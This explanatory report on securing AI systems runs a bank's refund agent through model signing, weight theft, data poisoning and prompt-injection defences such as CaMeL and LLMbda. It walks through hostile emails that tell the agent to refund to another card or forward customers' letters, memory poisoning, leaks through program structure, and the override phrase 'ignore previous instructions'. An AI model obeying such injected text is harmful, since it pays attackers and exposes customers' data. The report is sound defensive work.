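A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing even one weight in a model gives a completely different hash. Farinha (2026) published a SHA-256 hash of the data from the study *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* so that readers can check they have the right file.

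Someone who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash published next to it. A digital signature addresses this problem by using a pair of keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key.

1. The developer computes the hash of the finished model file.
2. The developer uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash.
3. The customer downloads the file and signature, and computes the file's hash again.
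4. The customer uses the public key to check that the signature matches this hash.

As long as the signature scheme is sound, only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes the check.

Suppose an intruder breaks into the server from which the bank downloads its model and replaces the file with a version that approves any complaint containing a certain phrase. The intruder also changes the published hash to match. When the bank's software computes the new file's hash, the supplier's signature doesn't match it, so the software doesn't load the model. The intruder can't produce a valid signature for the new file, because the supplier keeps the private key on another machine.

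Suppose the intruder had instead planted poisoned documents on the web a year earlier, and the supplier unknowingly collected them, trained on them and signed the resulting model. The bank's check would still succeed, because the file is the one the supplier released. The signature is good evidence of who released the model and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the model was safe when it was signed.

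Provenance records document how a model was made. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building security into each stage of machine learning, calls for a signed record of every model's dataset versions, training settings and computing infrastructure. A data scientist and a security engineer would both have to approve each version. If the record also includes hashes of the training data and the finished model, a bank using the model can check that its copy matches the training run the supplier describes.

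The provenance record for the poisoned model would accurately list the dataset that contained the poisoned documents, with no sign that anything was wrong. But if someone discovered those documents later, the supplier could use its records to find every model trained on them.

### What an AI bill of materials lists and omits

An AI bill of materials lists the parts of an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists each package in a product with its version and supplier. When researchers announce a flaw in a package, an organisation can search these lists to see which of its products contain it. The AI version typically adds models and datasets, with details such as their sources, versions, licences and hashes, and records any existing model the developer started from.

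For the bank's agent, the list might include the language model, the example complaints the supplier used to adapt it, and the package that connects it to the inbox. The list wouldn't normally show whether any of the examples were poisoned, how the model responds to a hostile email, or what permissions the bank has given the agent. A list of the finished product's parts may also leave out the tools used to build it, including any compromised scanner. A supplier that rents its model from another company may know little about the training data.

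The list also depends on how well developers document their work. Appel's research review, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), found that existing documentation standards leave out security and that developers often don't follow them. In a 2022 study that Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a model card, a standard summary of a model's purpose, training and limitations. Fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases. Those figures are several years old, but a bill of materials compiled from such records would have large gaps. Appel proposes adding a security section to the existing standards.

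### Keeping the weights from thieves

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and retrain it for other purposes. Encryption protects weights in storage, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to use them, and a developer with many customers runs copies on many machines. Developers therefore also need to limit who can reach those machines and how much data can leave them.

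In a 2024 report for RAND, a US research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by which attackers a developer could probably stop. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the report covers 38 methods of attack.

| Level | Attackers that the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
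| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states' hacking agencies, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

SL5 is extremely demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write detailed requirements for the level, describes attackers with the resources of a state and skills years beyond anything publicly known.

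*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, judges leading AI developers' security to be broadly equivalent to Security Level 3 (SL3), which would leave them exposed to attacks by capable states. This assessment covers the industry as a whole and is hard for outsiders to confirm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) notes that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or corporate financial statements.

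A good grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, is weak evidence that a company's model weights would be hard to steal. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the index rated nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. None of the six domains is named for security, and the reviewers relied on public materials.

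Some of the stronger protections still need work. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. The experts' top ten priorities included confidential computing (using special hardware to protect weights even while the model is running), a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, and methods for auditing AI companies' security. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits and could benefit from the recommendation.

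Rivals can also gain a lot from the techniques that developers use to improve their models, even without taking the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain these techniques. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its techniques are spread across code, documents and employees' memories, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

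If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, theft is no longer a concern, but integrity still is. The developer can't recall the copies, so a flaw discovered later will remain in each copy until its user replaces the file.

### What developers do in practice

There is little evidence on how well developers apply these controls, but lack of awareness seems to be part of the problem. Appel describes an interview study in which almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% hadn't heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned, including poisoning and evasion.

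Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed professionals about their backgrounds and their concern about attacks on machine learning. People with education or work experience in security tended to be more concerned, whereas the link with a machine-learning background was not statistically significant. But the survey had only 12 participants, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference. The p-values for work experience were also close, at 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, just either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. The survey is therefore only weak evidence that machine-learning engineers need more security training.

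Zhang and colleagues tested part of their SecMLOps framework on a system that detects pedestrians in street images. They poisoned the training data by altering about 10% of the pedestrian labels, so that the system would learn to mistake objects such as trees and streetlights for people. This raised the miss rate, roughly the share of pedestrians the system overlooked, from 9.9% to 21.7%. With the framework's defences, the miss rate under the same attack was 12.8%. When the researchers combined poisoning with subtle changes to the images given to the trained system, the defences reduced the miss rate from 46.2% to 17.6%.

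The defences raised the miss rate without any attack from 9.9% to 11.4%. In a separate comparison, the most heavily defended version missed 23.65% of pedestrians, against 11.3% with no defence, and took 450 rounds of training to converge instead of 290. For a self-driving car, those extra misses could matter as much as the attack.

The experiment covers only a small part of the framework. It tested four training techniques, such as stopping training early and including altered images among the examples, but not the signed records, access rules or staff roles that make up much of the rest. The framework's developers ran the experiment themselves. They poisoned 10% of the labels, which is a very different attack from hiding 250 documents among billions of tokens. The results support using those techniques in image recognition, but they provide little evidence about whether the framework would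 protect the bank's language model.

Coding agents may write insecure code partly because nobody has told them what security the task requires. This matters to the bank if its supplier uses such an agent to write the code that enforces the refund limits. Farinha gave an agent 59 short programming tasks, with and without relevant security requirements. The agent's code passed every security test in 44.1% of tasks without the requirements and 78.0% with them.

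The code also has to work, and the number of tasks that passed all the security and functional tests rose only from 12 to 18, which could be chance (p = 0.109). On a second benchmark, with 28 web applications, a model given the requirements produced 18 that were both working and secure, compared with 17 without them. Some failures occurred because the code was stricter than the tests allowed for. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a password of five.

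Farinha wrote the manual that the requirements came from and built the tool that delivered them. Each experiment also used only one model and one attempt per task. Even so, the improvement on the first set of security tests is large, and writing down requirements takes little effort. The supplier would still have to test that the stricter code pays refunds to customers who are owed them.

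## Designing AI agents to withstand hostile input

The bank can make successful attacks rarer by training its model to resist hostile emails and filtering out the obvious ones. But only the design of the software around the model can put a firm limit on the damage, by ensuring that even a successful attack achieves little.

### Why training and filtering fall short

Training a model to put the developer's instructions first, marking untrusted text and scanning for signs of an attack all make prompt injection harder. Microsoft found that marking helped, and David C notes that even enclosing the text in XML tags (labels that show where a passage begins and ends) can help. But none of these measures gives a language model the firm boundary between instructions and data that protects a database from SQL injection, so the model may still follow instructions in a marked email.

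Filters that look for known attack phrases are weaker still. The bank could block every email containing "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can word the same instruction in more ways than a filter can list.

Even a very good defence leaves the bank exposed, because emails cost almost nothing to send. If a defence stops 99% of hostile emails, and each email has the same independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of n emails succeeds is

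1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is 63% after 100 emails and over 99% after 500. An attacker who knows how the defence works may need far fewer.

Undefended agents have done much worse than this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,054 indirect injections, which succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models, but a bank would need a rate very close to zero.

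David C therefore wants developers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that constrains what the system can do, and to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases but few had protected them, and defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. Companies that add agents to everything and redesign them later could repeat that experience. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) takes a similar position and urges organisations to put controls in the software around the model, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*.

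### Limiting what the agent can reach

The simplest structural safeguard is least privilege, which ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends for all agents. It also recommends limiting each tool call to what both the access rights of the person who invoked the agent and a separate authorisation for the agent's task permit.

Suppose an employee who can open any account asks the agent to handle an email from one customer, Maria. The task's authorisation covers only Maria's account, so the agent can't read any others. An instruction in the email to list other customers' balances would fail even if the model tried to follow it. The bank would need to confirm Maria's identity through its own login system, because anyone can put her name in an email.

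The bank also has to check what the agent is doing, not just that it has logged in properly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

A sandbox applies least privilege to the agent's computer by restricting which files and network connections the agent can use. The network limits matter because an agent with free access to the web can leak data without sending anyone a message. If the agent follows an instruction in an email to open a page whose address includes Maria's account number, the website's owner can read the number in the site's logs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of a travel assistant that can open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, and none that it has composed itself.

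Neither measure stops the agent from misusing a tool it needs. For example, the bank's agent has to issue refunds, and Maria may be the attacker.

### Asking a person first

The bank could require an employee to approve each refund. ASD's manual previously recommended that AI applications flag actions the organisation had defined as risky. In September 2026, ASD changed the recommendation to require human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action.

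Approval is useful only if the employee examines the request properly. Syed and colleagues list two weaknesses of designs that rely on it: approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many requests, and automation bias, in which they tend to trust a machine's suggestion. The bank's workload would encourage both. At the limit of 200 refunds a day, an employee who spent two minutes on each would need six hours and 40 minutes. If nearly all the refunds are genuine, the employee will soon learn that approving them is almost always correct.

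The bank can reduce the problem by asking for an employee's approval less often. Ordinary code can check the records for two identical charges and pay small refunds automatically, which leaves the employee with the large or unusual ones. The approval screen should also show the charges from the bank's records. An email that fooled the agent may have influenced the agent's summary of the case, so an employee who reads only the summary could make the same mistake.

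Some requests need a check outside the system. ASD recommends that staff confirm a requester's identity, by a method agreed beforehand or through an independent channel, before they change bank details or carry out a financial transaction. This check would help if someone emailed to ask for a refund to a new card.

### The Rule of Two

Designers also need a way to decide which agents require supervision. Meta proposes that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following properties in one session:

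- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person should approve its actions, or they should be checked in some other reliable way. The most serious attacks depend on all three, because the attacker has to get an instruction into the agent, reach something valuable and use the agent to act on it. The rule draws on a similar one for the Chromium web browser and on the software developer Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta".

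The bank's agent has all three. Removing A would mean reading email only from trusted senders, which would defeat the purpose of the agent. Without B, it could explain how to dispute a charge but couldn't look at the account. Removing C suits the bank best, since the agent could still draft refunds for an employee to issue.

An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet and then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal data. The switch has to be one-way because hostile text from the internet may still be in the prompt.

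The rule is easy to apply but crude. A £1 refund and a £10,000 transfer both count as changing something, so the bank still needs its limits on amounts. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, for example by giving an employee a false summary. Meta says the rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's response, and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

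An agent that reads untrusted text can still use powerful tools fairly safely if the text has little influence over which tools the agent uses. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to limit that influence.

| Pattern | How it works | Example at the bank | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see the results | It chooses "send dispute form" or "pass to staff" | Cause the wrong choice from the list |
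| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its plan before it reads untrusted text | Look up the account, check for a duplicate, reply | Change the wording of the reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and gives a restricted answer; another step combines the answers | Each call says whether one email reports a double charge | Cause a wrong answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | The second model finds the name of the shop | Cause it to return the wrong name |
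| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools | The program finds and refunds duplicate charges | Put false values into the program |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes text from the prompt when later steps don't need it | It deletes the email after choosing a database query | Influence the choice of query |

The map-reduce pattern limits the harm a hostile file can do by restricting the model's answers. Suppose an agent has to find the invoices in a folder and send them to an accountant. If one model reads the whole folder, an instruction in a hostile file could make it send every other file to someone else. With map-reduce, a separate model call reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. A hostile file can still cause a wrong answer about itself, but a yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction to the next step. Ordinary code has to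 enforce the yes-or-no format, because a manipulated model might return something else.

Plan-then-execute has a different strength because a person or program can inspect the plan in advance. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version in which the system checks the complete plan against security policies and allows no changes once execution starts. This makes the agent less flexible. If Maria's email turns out to be about a stolen card, a plan for double charges won't help unless it already includes a step for passing unexpected cases to staff.

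### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which combines several of these patterns. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. That pattern stops untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions, but an attacker can still corrupt the details of those actions, such as who receives a payment. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from.

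As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on one of its successors, explains, CaMeL has three main parts:

- The planner is a language model that reads the user's trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts whatever information the program asks for. It has no tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches tags to each value to record its origin, and checks a policy before each tool call.

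Suppose the bank gives the planner a standing request: refund any double charge that a customer reports. The planner might write this program, in which the refund tool always pays the card that made the original payment:

```
email = get_email(message_id)
shop = ask_quarantined_model(email.text, "Which shop is this about?")
duplicates = find_duplicate_charges(email.customer)
for charge in duplicates:
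    if charge.shop == shop:
        refund(charge.id)
```

Maria now sends a hostile email. It complains about a shoe shop, then tells the AI to refund £100 to a different card and forward her other customers' letters.

1. The planner writes the program without seeing the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags its text as coming from a customer.
3. The quarantined model reads the text, falls for the trick, and answers "forward all letters" when it should name a shop. The interpreter stores this answer as a piece of text and tags it as derived from the email.
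4. Ordinary code finds the duplicate charges in Maria's account. None of them comes from a shop called "forward all letters", so the program ends without a refund.

The email couldn't make the agent forward letters because the program has no code to do that. If the email had made the quarantined model name a different shop, Maria could have gained at most a refund for a charge that the bank's records already showed as a duplicate.

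The tags matter when an action uses something from the email. Suppose the bank wants to refund customers whose old cards have closed. The program asks the quarantined model for the new card number in the email and passes it to the refund tool. The dual-LLM pattern alone would allow this, and a fooled model could supply an accomplice's card number. In CaMeL, the number's tag shows that it came from the email. If the bank's policy allows only card numbers from its own records, the interpreter blocks the refund. It also blocks refunds to honest customers with new cards, so an employee has to handle those.

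### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions, but not whether what it writes is true. Part of the guarantee comes from the dual-LLM pattern. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which contains computer-checked proofs about several agent designs, states that part. Because the plan is fixed, an injection can't add a tool call and can only make the plan use a wrong answer. CaMeL adds tags and policies that restrict which of those answers can reach which tools.

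This protection depends on several assumptions:

- The policies are correct. If the bank forgot to restrict card numbers, the interpreter would let the refund go to the accomplice.
- The user's request is trustworthy. The planner reads the request directly and does what it asks. If the bank's supplier had treated the customer's email as the request, an attacker could have written instructions for the planner.
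- Text can't do serious harm by itself. CaMeL doesn't prevent a false summary, and if an employee believes the summary and makes a payment, the loss occurs outside the system.
- The interpreter, tags and tools work as intended. An error in any of them could let through an action that the policy forbids.

CaMeL suits an assistant whose user is honest but whose incoming mail may be malicious. The bank's customers may also be malicious, so the bank must write the request itself and treat everything from customers as data.

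Following correct policies can also lead to a bad decision. Maria could buy two identical pairs of shoes and report a double charge. The records would seem to support her, and the agent would pay. A clerk might make the same mistake, so the bank would need the same fraud checks with or without AI.

### Test results and costs

Researchers have mainly tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and others that simulates settings such as an email account, a bank and a travel agency. The agent receives ordinary tasks, and in the attacked runs some of the data it reads contains a hidden instruction. AgentDojo measures how often the attacker's instruction succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task, which is called utility.

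In the latest version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee, seven percentage points fewer than the 84% solved by an undefended system. The first version of the paper gave 67% for CaMeL. These figures measure completed tasks, not blocked attacks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this cost as modest and says that CaMeL is substantially more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences. Of these, tool filtering removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need, spotlighting marks untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. The paper predicts that CaMeL's cost will fall as models get better at planning and writing code.

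The loss of utility was much greater for banking tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking suite. A likely reason is that tasks such as paying a bill require the agent to take the amount and recipient from a document that the policy doesn't trust. The bank could send each blocked payment to an employee for approval, but too many requests would bring back the problem of approval fatigue.

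CaMeL also needs extra model calls to read untrusted text, and someone has to write a policy for each sensitive tool and keep it up to date. The bank can probably manage this for a refund tool and a few database queries, but doing so for a general office assistant with hundreds of tools would be much harder.

AgentDojo also leaves out some attacks. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tested attacks lasting from one session to another. If the bank's agent kept notes on each customer, an attacker could plant a false note by email this week and use it to obtain a refund next month. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that planted entries in agents' memories 98.2% of the time, using only ordinary queries. CaMeL's tags would help only if the memory stored them with the notes.

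### Leaks through the program's structure

CaMeL's tags can also miss information that reaches an outsider indirectly. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program reveals whether a customer's balance is above a threshold. Two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, start out true and public.

1. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false.
2. If `tmp` is still true, the program sets `rich` to false.
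3. If `rich` is still true, the program sends an email to an outsider.

When the balance is high, the program skips the change to `rich` in the second step. CaMeL tags a variable as secret only if the program changes it, so `rich` remains public and the policy allows the email. When the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. Either way, the outsider learns something about the balance.

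The attack would work only if the planner wrote a program of this unusual form, and the planner writes its programs without seeing any hostile text. The example therefore matters to the bank more as a gap in the guarantee than as an easy attack.

A second leak comes from the loop that retries when a program fails. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on secret data, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question. An attacker who can repeat the process could recover a secret piece by piece. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify one. CaMeL doesn't track information through this loop because the loop lies outside the interpreter.

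*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds a similar problem with tags that track data but not the choices a program makes. Suppose the bank keeps a private note on whether it is investigating Maria for fraud, and the quarantined model reads the note together with her email. In the email, Maria tells the model to answer "yes" only if there is an investigation. The program then uses the answer to choose between two standard replies. Neither reply contains the note, but Maria can tell from the one she receives whether she is being investigated.

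To close gaps like these, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that passes labels on at every step. In its simplest form, a value can carry the label U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. A result carries every label of the values that went into it:

label(result) = label(x) ∪ label(y).

A reply based on Maria's email (U) and her balance (S) therefore carries both labels. The refund tool can reject a card number labelled U, and the email tool can block text labelled S from being sent to an outsider.

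The researchers proved a property called noninterference, whereas CaMeL has no comparable theorem. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their secret data, someone allowed to see only public data will see the same results with the same probabilities. The proof allows for what that person might learn from whether the program finishes. The researchers wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the proofs cover the interpreter that actually calls the model.

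Real systems sometimes need exceptions. For example, if ordinary code confirms that the card number in Maria's email belongs to her, the bank may want to trust the number. LLMbda has an explicit instruction, `endorse`, that removes the untrusted label and leaves any secret label in place. An auditor could search a program for each use of `endorse` and check whether the bank had a good reason for it, which is much easier than looking for accidental gaps in the tracking.

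RANDORI, an agent built in LLMbda, resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks with its checks on as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. This suggests that strong enforcement need not halve an agent's utility, though the comparison covers only one part of one benchmark. The two successful attacks don't contradict the proof, which shows that the labels work correctly, not that the bank's policies forbid every harmful action.

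CaMeL checks its policies as each tool call comes up, so it may block a forbidden refund only after telling the customer to expect the money. *CaMeLoT*, another successor, also checks the program before it runs, using temporal logic, a way of stating rules about the order of events. The bank might require a check for duplicates before every refund, and an eventual reply to every complaint.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with injections that pass from one agent to another. Two agents that are each safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, if an inbox agent sends its findings to a billing agent that treats them as a trusted request, the billing agent's planner may read the attacker's words.

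### Australia's guidance on the software around the model

ASD (2026) calls the software around a model a harness, which includes the parts that plan, use tools, check outputs and coordinate several agents. CaMeL's interpreter and the code that limits the bank's refunds are each part of a harness. In its July 2026 update, which was mainly about using AI to find software flaws, ASD said that a mid-tier model with a good harness can match the results of top models. Separate ASD guidance covers how an agent's harness affects security, governance and operational risk.

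The September changes to ASD's manual contain the most specific advice. ASD recommends that agents treat external content as untrusted even after the system has checked and cleaned it. This would rule out the common shortcut of having one model summarise an email and another treat the summary as safe. External content also shouldn't be able to override the agent's instructions, permissions or approval requirements. Marking the content or training the model can't guarantee this for instructions inside a prompt, but a harness can enforce it for permissions and approvals by keeping them in ordinary code that the content never reaches.

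The manual also recommends keeping a register of agents. The bank's entry would list the agent's owner, purpose, accounts, tools, permissions and data, so an auditor could check the live system against it.

ASD recommends logging every tool call, external request and output in enough detail to investigate an incident. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to get an injection right, so failed tool calls in the log may also give early warning of an attack. If the bank's harness blocked six refunds to new cards in one morning, all from the same customer, an employee should probably read that customer's emails promptly.

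## What AI assurance tools measure

An assessor would have plenty to examine in the bank's refund limits, access policies and logs. But many assurance tools collect evidence about other qualities, such as whether a system treats groups of people equally or whether anyone can explain its decisions.

### How a tool reaches a verdict

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, describes six types of tool that governments and international bodies publish.

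| Type | How it produces a verdict | Use on the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | Readers compare their system with general advice | Staff read that agents need limited permissions and judge whether theirs has them |
| Self-assessment questionnaire | Staff answer questions about the system | They answer that they have a plan for incidents |
| Process framework | The organisation works through a series of steps | A manager approves the risk assessment before launch |
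| Technical framework | Testers follow a specified method of measurement | They compare refund rates between age groups |
| Software | A program analyses the system's data or behaviour | It calculates the refund rates |
| Score or classification | A rule converts answers or measurements into a number or grade | The agent receives a "medium risk" rating |

Many tools combine several types. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (2019) contains guidance and questions, and turns the answers into a score. Singapore's AI Verify (2022) combines guidance with a technical framework and software. A questionnaire depends on what staff know and are willing to report, whereas software can measure the system directly, but only in the ways the software's developers chose.

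### Two questionnaires

The Unofficial OWASP Agentic Top 10 Checklist, listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, is a free self-assessment for a single AI agent. Its 30 checks all concern security. They cover ten risks from a list by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, including goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents. OWASP has not endorsed the checklist.

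For each check, the user records evidence, gaps and next actions. Under tool misuse, the bank might enter its £100 refund limit as evidence, note that nobody has tried a refund to a different card, and schedule a test. This gives the bank a useful list of things to verify, but filling in the checklist doesn't involve sending the agent any emails. If the bank wrongly believed that its code blocked refunds to other cards, it could record the block as evidence and never discover the mistake.

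New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development has a more general process for the algorithms it uses in its services. According to Kaye and Dixon, staff rate the severity and likelihood of each possible harm. A matrix converts the two ratings into a risk classification, and the project needs approval at three "gates". Depending on the risks, the ministry may recommend an outside technical, legal or ethical review. A companion framework covers privacy, human rights and ethics.

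Suppose the bank used a similar matrix. Its team might rate a wrong refund as moderately severe, because of the £100 limit, and unlikely, because the agent paid every refund correctly in trials with honest customers. The classification could then be too low to prompt an outside review. A team that knew about prompt injection would rate a wrong refund as much more likely. The matrix can't correct for gaps in the team's knowledge, and the interview study that Appel cites suggests that such gaps are common.

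### What fairness and explanation software calculates

The AI Bias Auditing Tool, another entry in the OECD catalogue, is a simple example of software that produces a measurement. The user uploads a table of decisions and chooses two columns, one for a sensitive attribute such as age and one for the outcome. The tool calculates each group's approval rate and then the demographic parity difference, which for two groups is

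difference = |approval rate of group A − approval rate of group B|.

Suppose the bank's agent approves 90 of 100 complaints from customers under 60 and 72 of 100 from older customers. The difference of 18 percentage points might lead the bank to investigate whether the agent misreads older customers' emails.

Now suppose that 18 of the 28 older customers whom the agent turned down try again with hostile emails, and all 18 get refunds they aren't owed. The approval rate is now 90% in both groups, so the difference falls to zero. The agent's fairness score has improved even though the agent has become less secure. The software calculated the score correctly, but the table it used records only who received a refund, not whether they were owed one.

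Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority developed AI Verify to improve the fairness, explainability and robustness of AI systems. Of these aims, robustness is the closest to security. For explainability, the software uses SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a method that adapts a formula from cooperative game theory to divide a model's output among its input features.

Suppose a separate model estimates the chance that a refund request is fraudulent, using only the size of the request and whether the card is new. It gives 10% for a typical request, 30% when only the amount is unusually large, 20% when only the card is new, and 60% when both are true. The effect of the large amount depends on the order in which the calculation adds the two features:

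- Added first, the amount raises the estimate from 10% to 30%, or by 20 points.
- Added after the new card, it raises the estimate from 20% to 60%, or by 40 points.

The amount's Shapley value is the average, 30 points. The same calculation gives the new card 20 points, and the two values add up to the full rise from 10% to 60%. With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so software usually has to approximate the values.

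Such an explanation might help an employee understand the fraud estimate, but it would be much less useful for catching prompt injection. If a similar method showed that one sentence in Maria's email strongly influenced the agent, that sentence could be an injected instruction or simply her complaint.

### The World Privacy Forum's review

Kaye and Dixon examined more than 30 tools and related projects from governments and international organisations, and reviewed in detail the 18 that met their definition of an AI governance tool. They excluded tools that companies publish. The "overwhelming majority" of the tools they reviewed emphasised fairness and explainability.

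Seven of the 18 tools, or just under 39%, mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised. The three were SHAP; LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a single output by sampling similar inputs at random and fitting a simpler model to the results; and fairness software that borrows the "four-fifths rule" from US employment law.

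| Tool | Criticised measures | How they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's standard terms for buying AI | LIME | As a possible explanation tool |
| Inter-American Development Bank's toolkit | Shapley values | In guidance and a workbook |
| India's responsible AI principles | SHAP, LIME | In a discussion of explainability |
| Singapore's Veritas, for finance | SHAP, LIME, four-fifths rule | In methods for assessing fairness and explaining outputs |
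| Singapore's AI Verify | SHAP, four-fifths rule | In the software package |
| US Government Accountability Office's framework | Four-fifths rule | Through software named as an example |
| OECD catalogue | All three | In 15 of its entries |

The review's main text refers to "at least 12" such entries in the OECD catalogue, but its appendix lists 15. Twelve of these are variants of SHAP or LIME, or related software, and the other three are fairness tools.

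The four-fifths rule comes from US guidelines of 1978. If the selection rate for one group of job applicants is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group, US agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of discrimination. The guidelines allow for exceptions in both directions, and in June 2023 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission described the rule as only an initial check in an investigation. Software often applies it without this context. The rule was not written for refunds, but a program that applied it to the refund example would not flag the 18-point gap, because 72% is exactly four fifths of 90%.

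Critics question how reliable SHAP and LIME explanations are and how well people understand them. SHAP's results depend on which features the user includes, and in one survey many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the values meant. LIME samples randomly, so it can give two different explanations of the same decision. Researchers have also shown that a system's developer can manipulate both methods. This is a security weakness in the assurance tools themselves, because a dishonest supplier could make a bad model look acceptable.

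In reaching the 39% figure, the review counted AI Verify, which runs SHAP, the same way as Chile's document, which only mentions that buyers could use LIME. It also counted Singapore's Veritas, although an earlier document from that project warned that explanation methods may introduce bias of their own. It counted the whole OECD catalogue as a single tool. The figure shows that governments were passing on criticised measures, sometimes inside software where users would be unlikely to notice them. The review covered only 18 tools, which weren't a random sample, so the figure can't show how common the problem is worldwide or how often it led anyone to a wrong decision.

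Kaye and Dixon's criteria concerned fairness and explainability, so they did not test whether the tools cover security. A tool could avoid all three criticised measures and still fail to address hostile emails, while a tool that mentioned SHAP could have excellent security tests.

Their recommendations apply more widely. They want the makers of tools to publish the results of any validation, explain where a tool is and isn't suitable, and accept complaints. They propose that makers repeatedly plan a test, run it, examine the results and improve the tool, and suggest that the tests include deliberate attacks on it. They also want each tool to carry a prominent notice of who financed, provided and published it. In TechRadar's *AI governance is now an even bigger problem*, Dixon described most of the tools in use as "kind of limping along", without established quality requirements or even a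 notice about conflicts of interest.

### Audit tools and the people who use them

A larger survey found a similar emphasis among tools for auditors. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 people who build or use such tools, from 24 organisations. They grouped the tools into seven stages of an audit:

- discovering harms;
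- identifying and managing standards;
- getting access to information that companies hold;
- collecting data independently;
- analysing performance;
- communicating the results;
- campaigning for change.

Most of the tools were for two stages, standards and performance. The text of the paper lists 184 tools for standards and 116 for performance, while its summary table lists 194 and 126. The standards group included 75 statements of principles and similar documents, and 41 checklists or other self-assessments. Only 8% of the tools in that group contained any code or data. The researchers found just two tools for communicating an audit's results.

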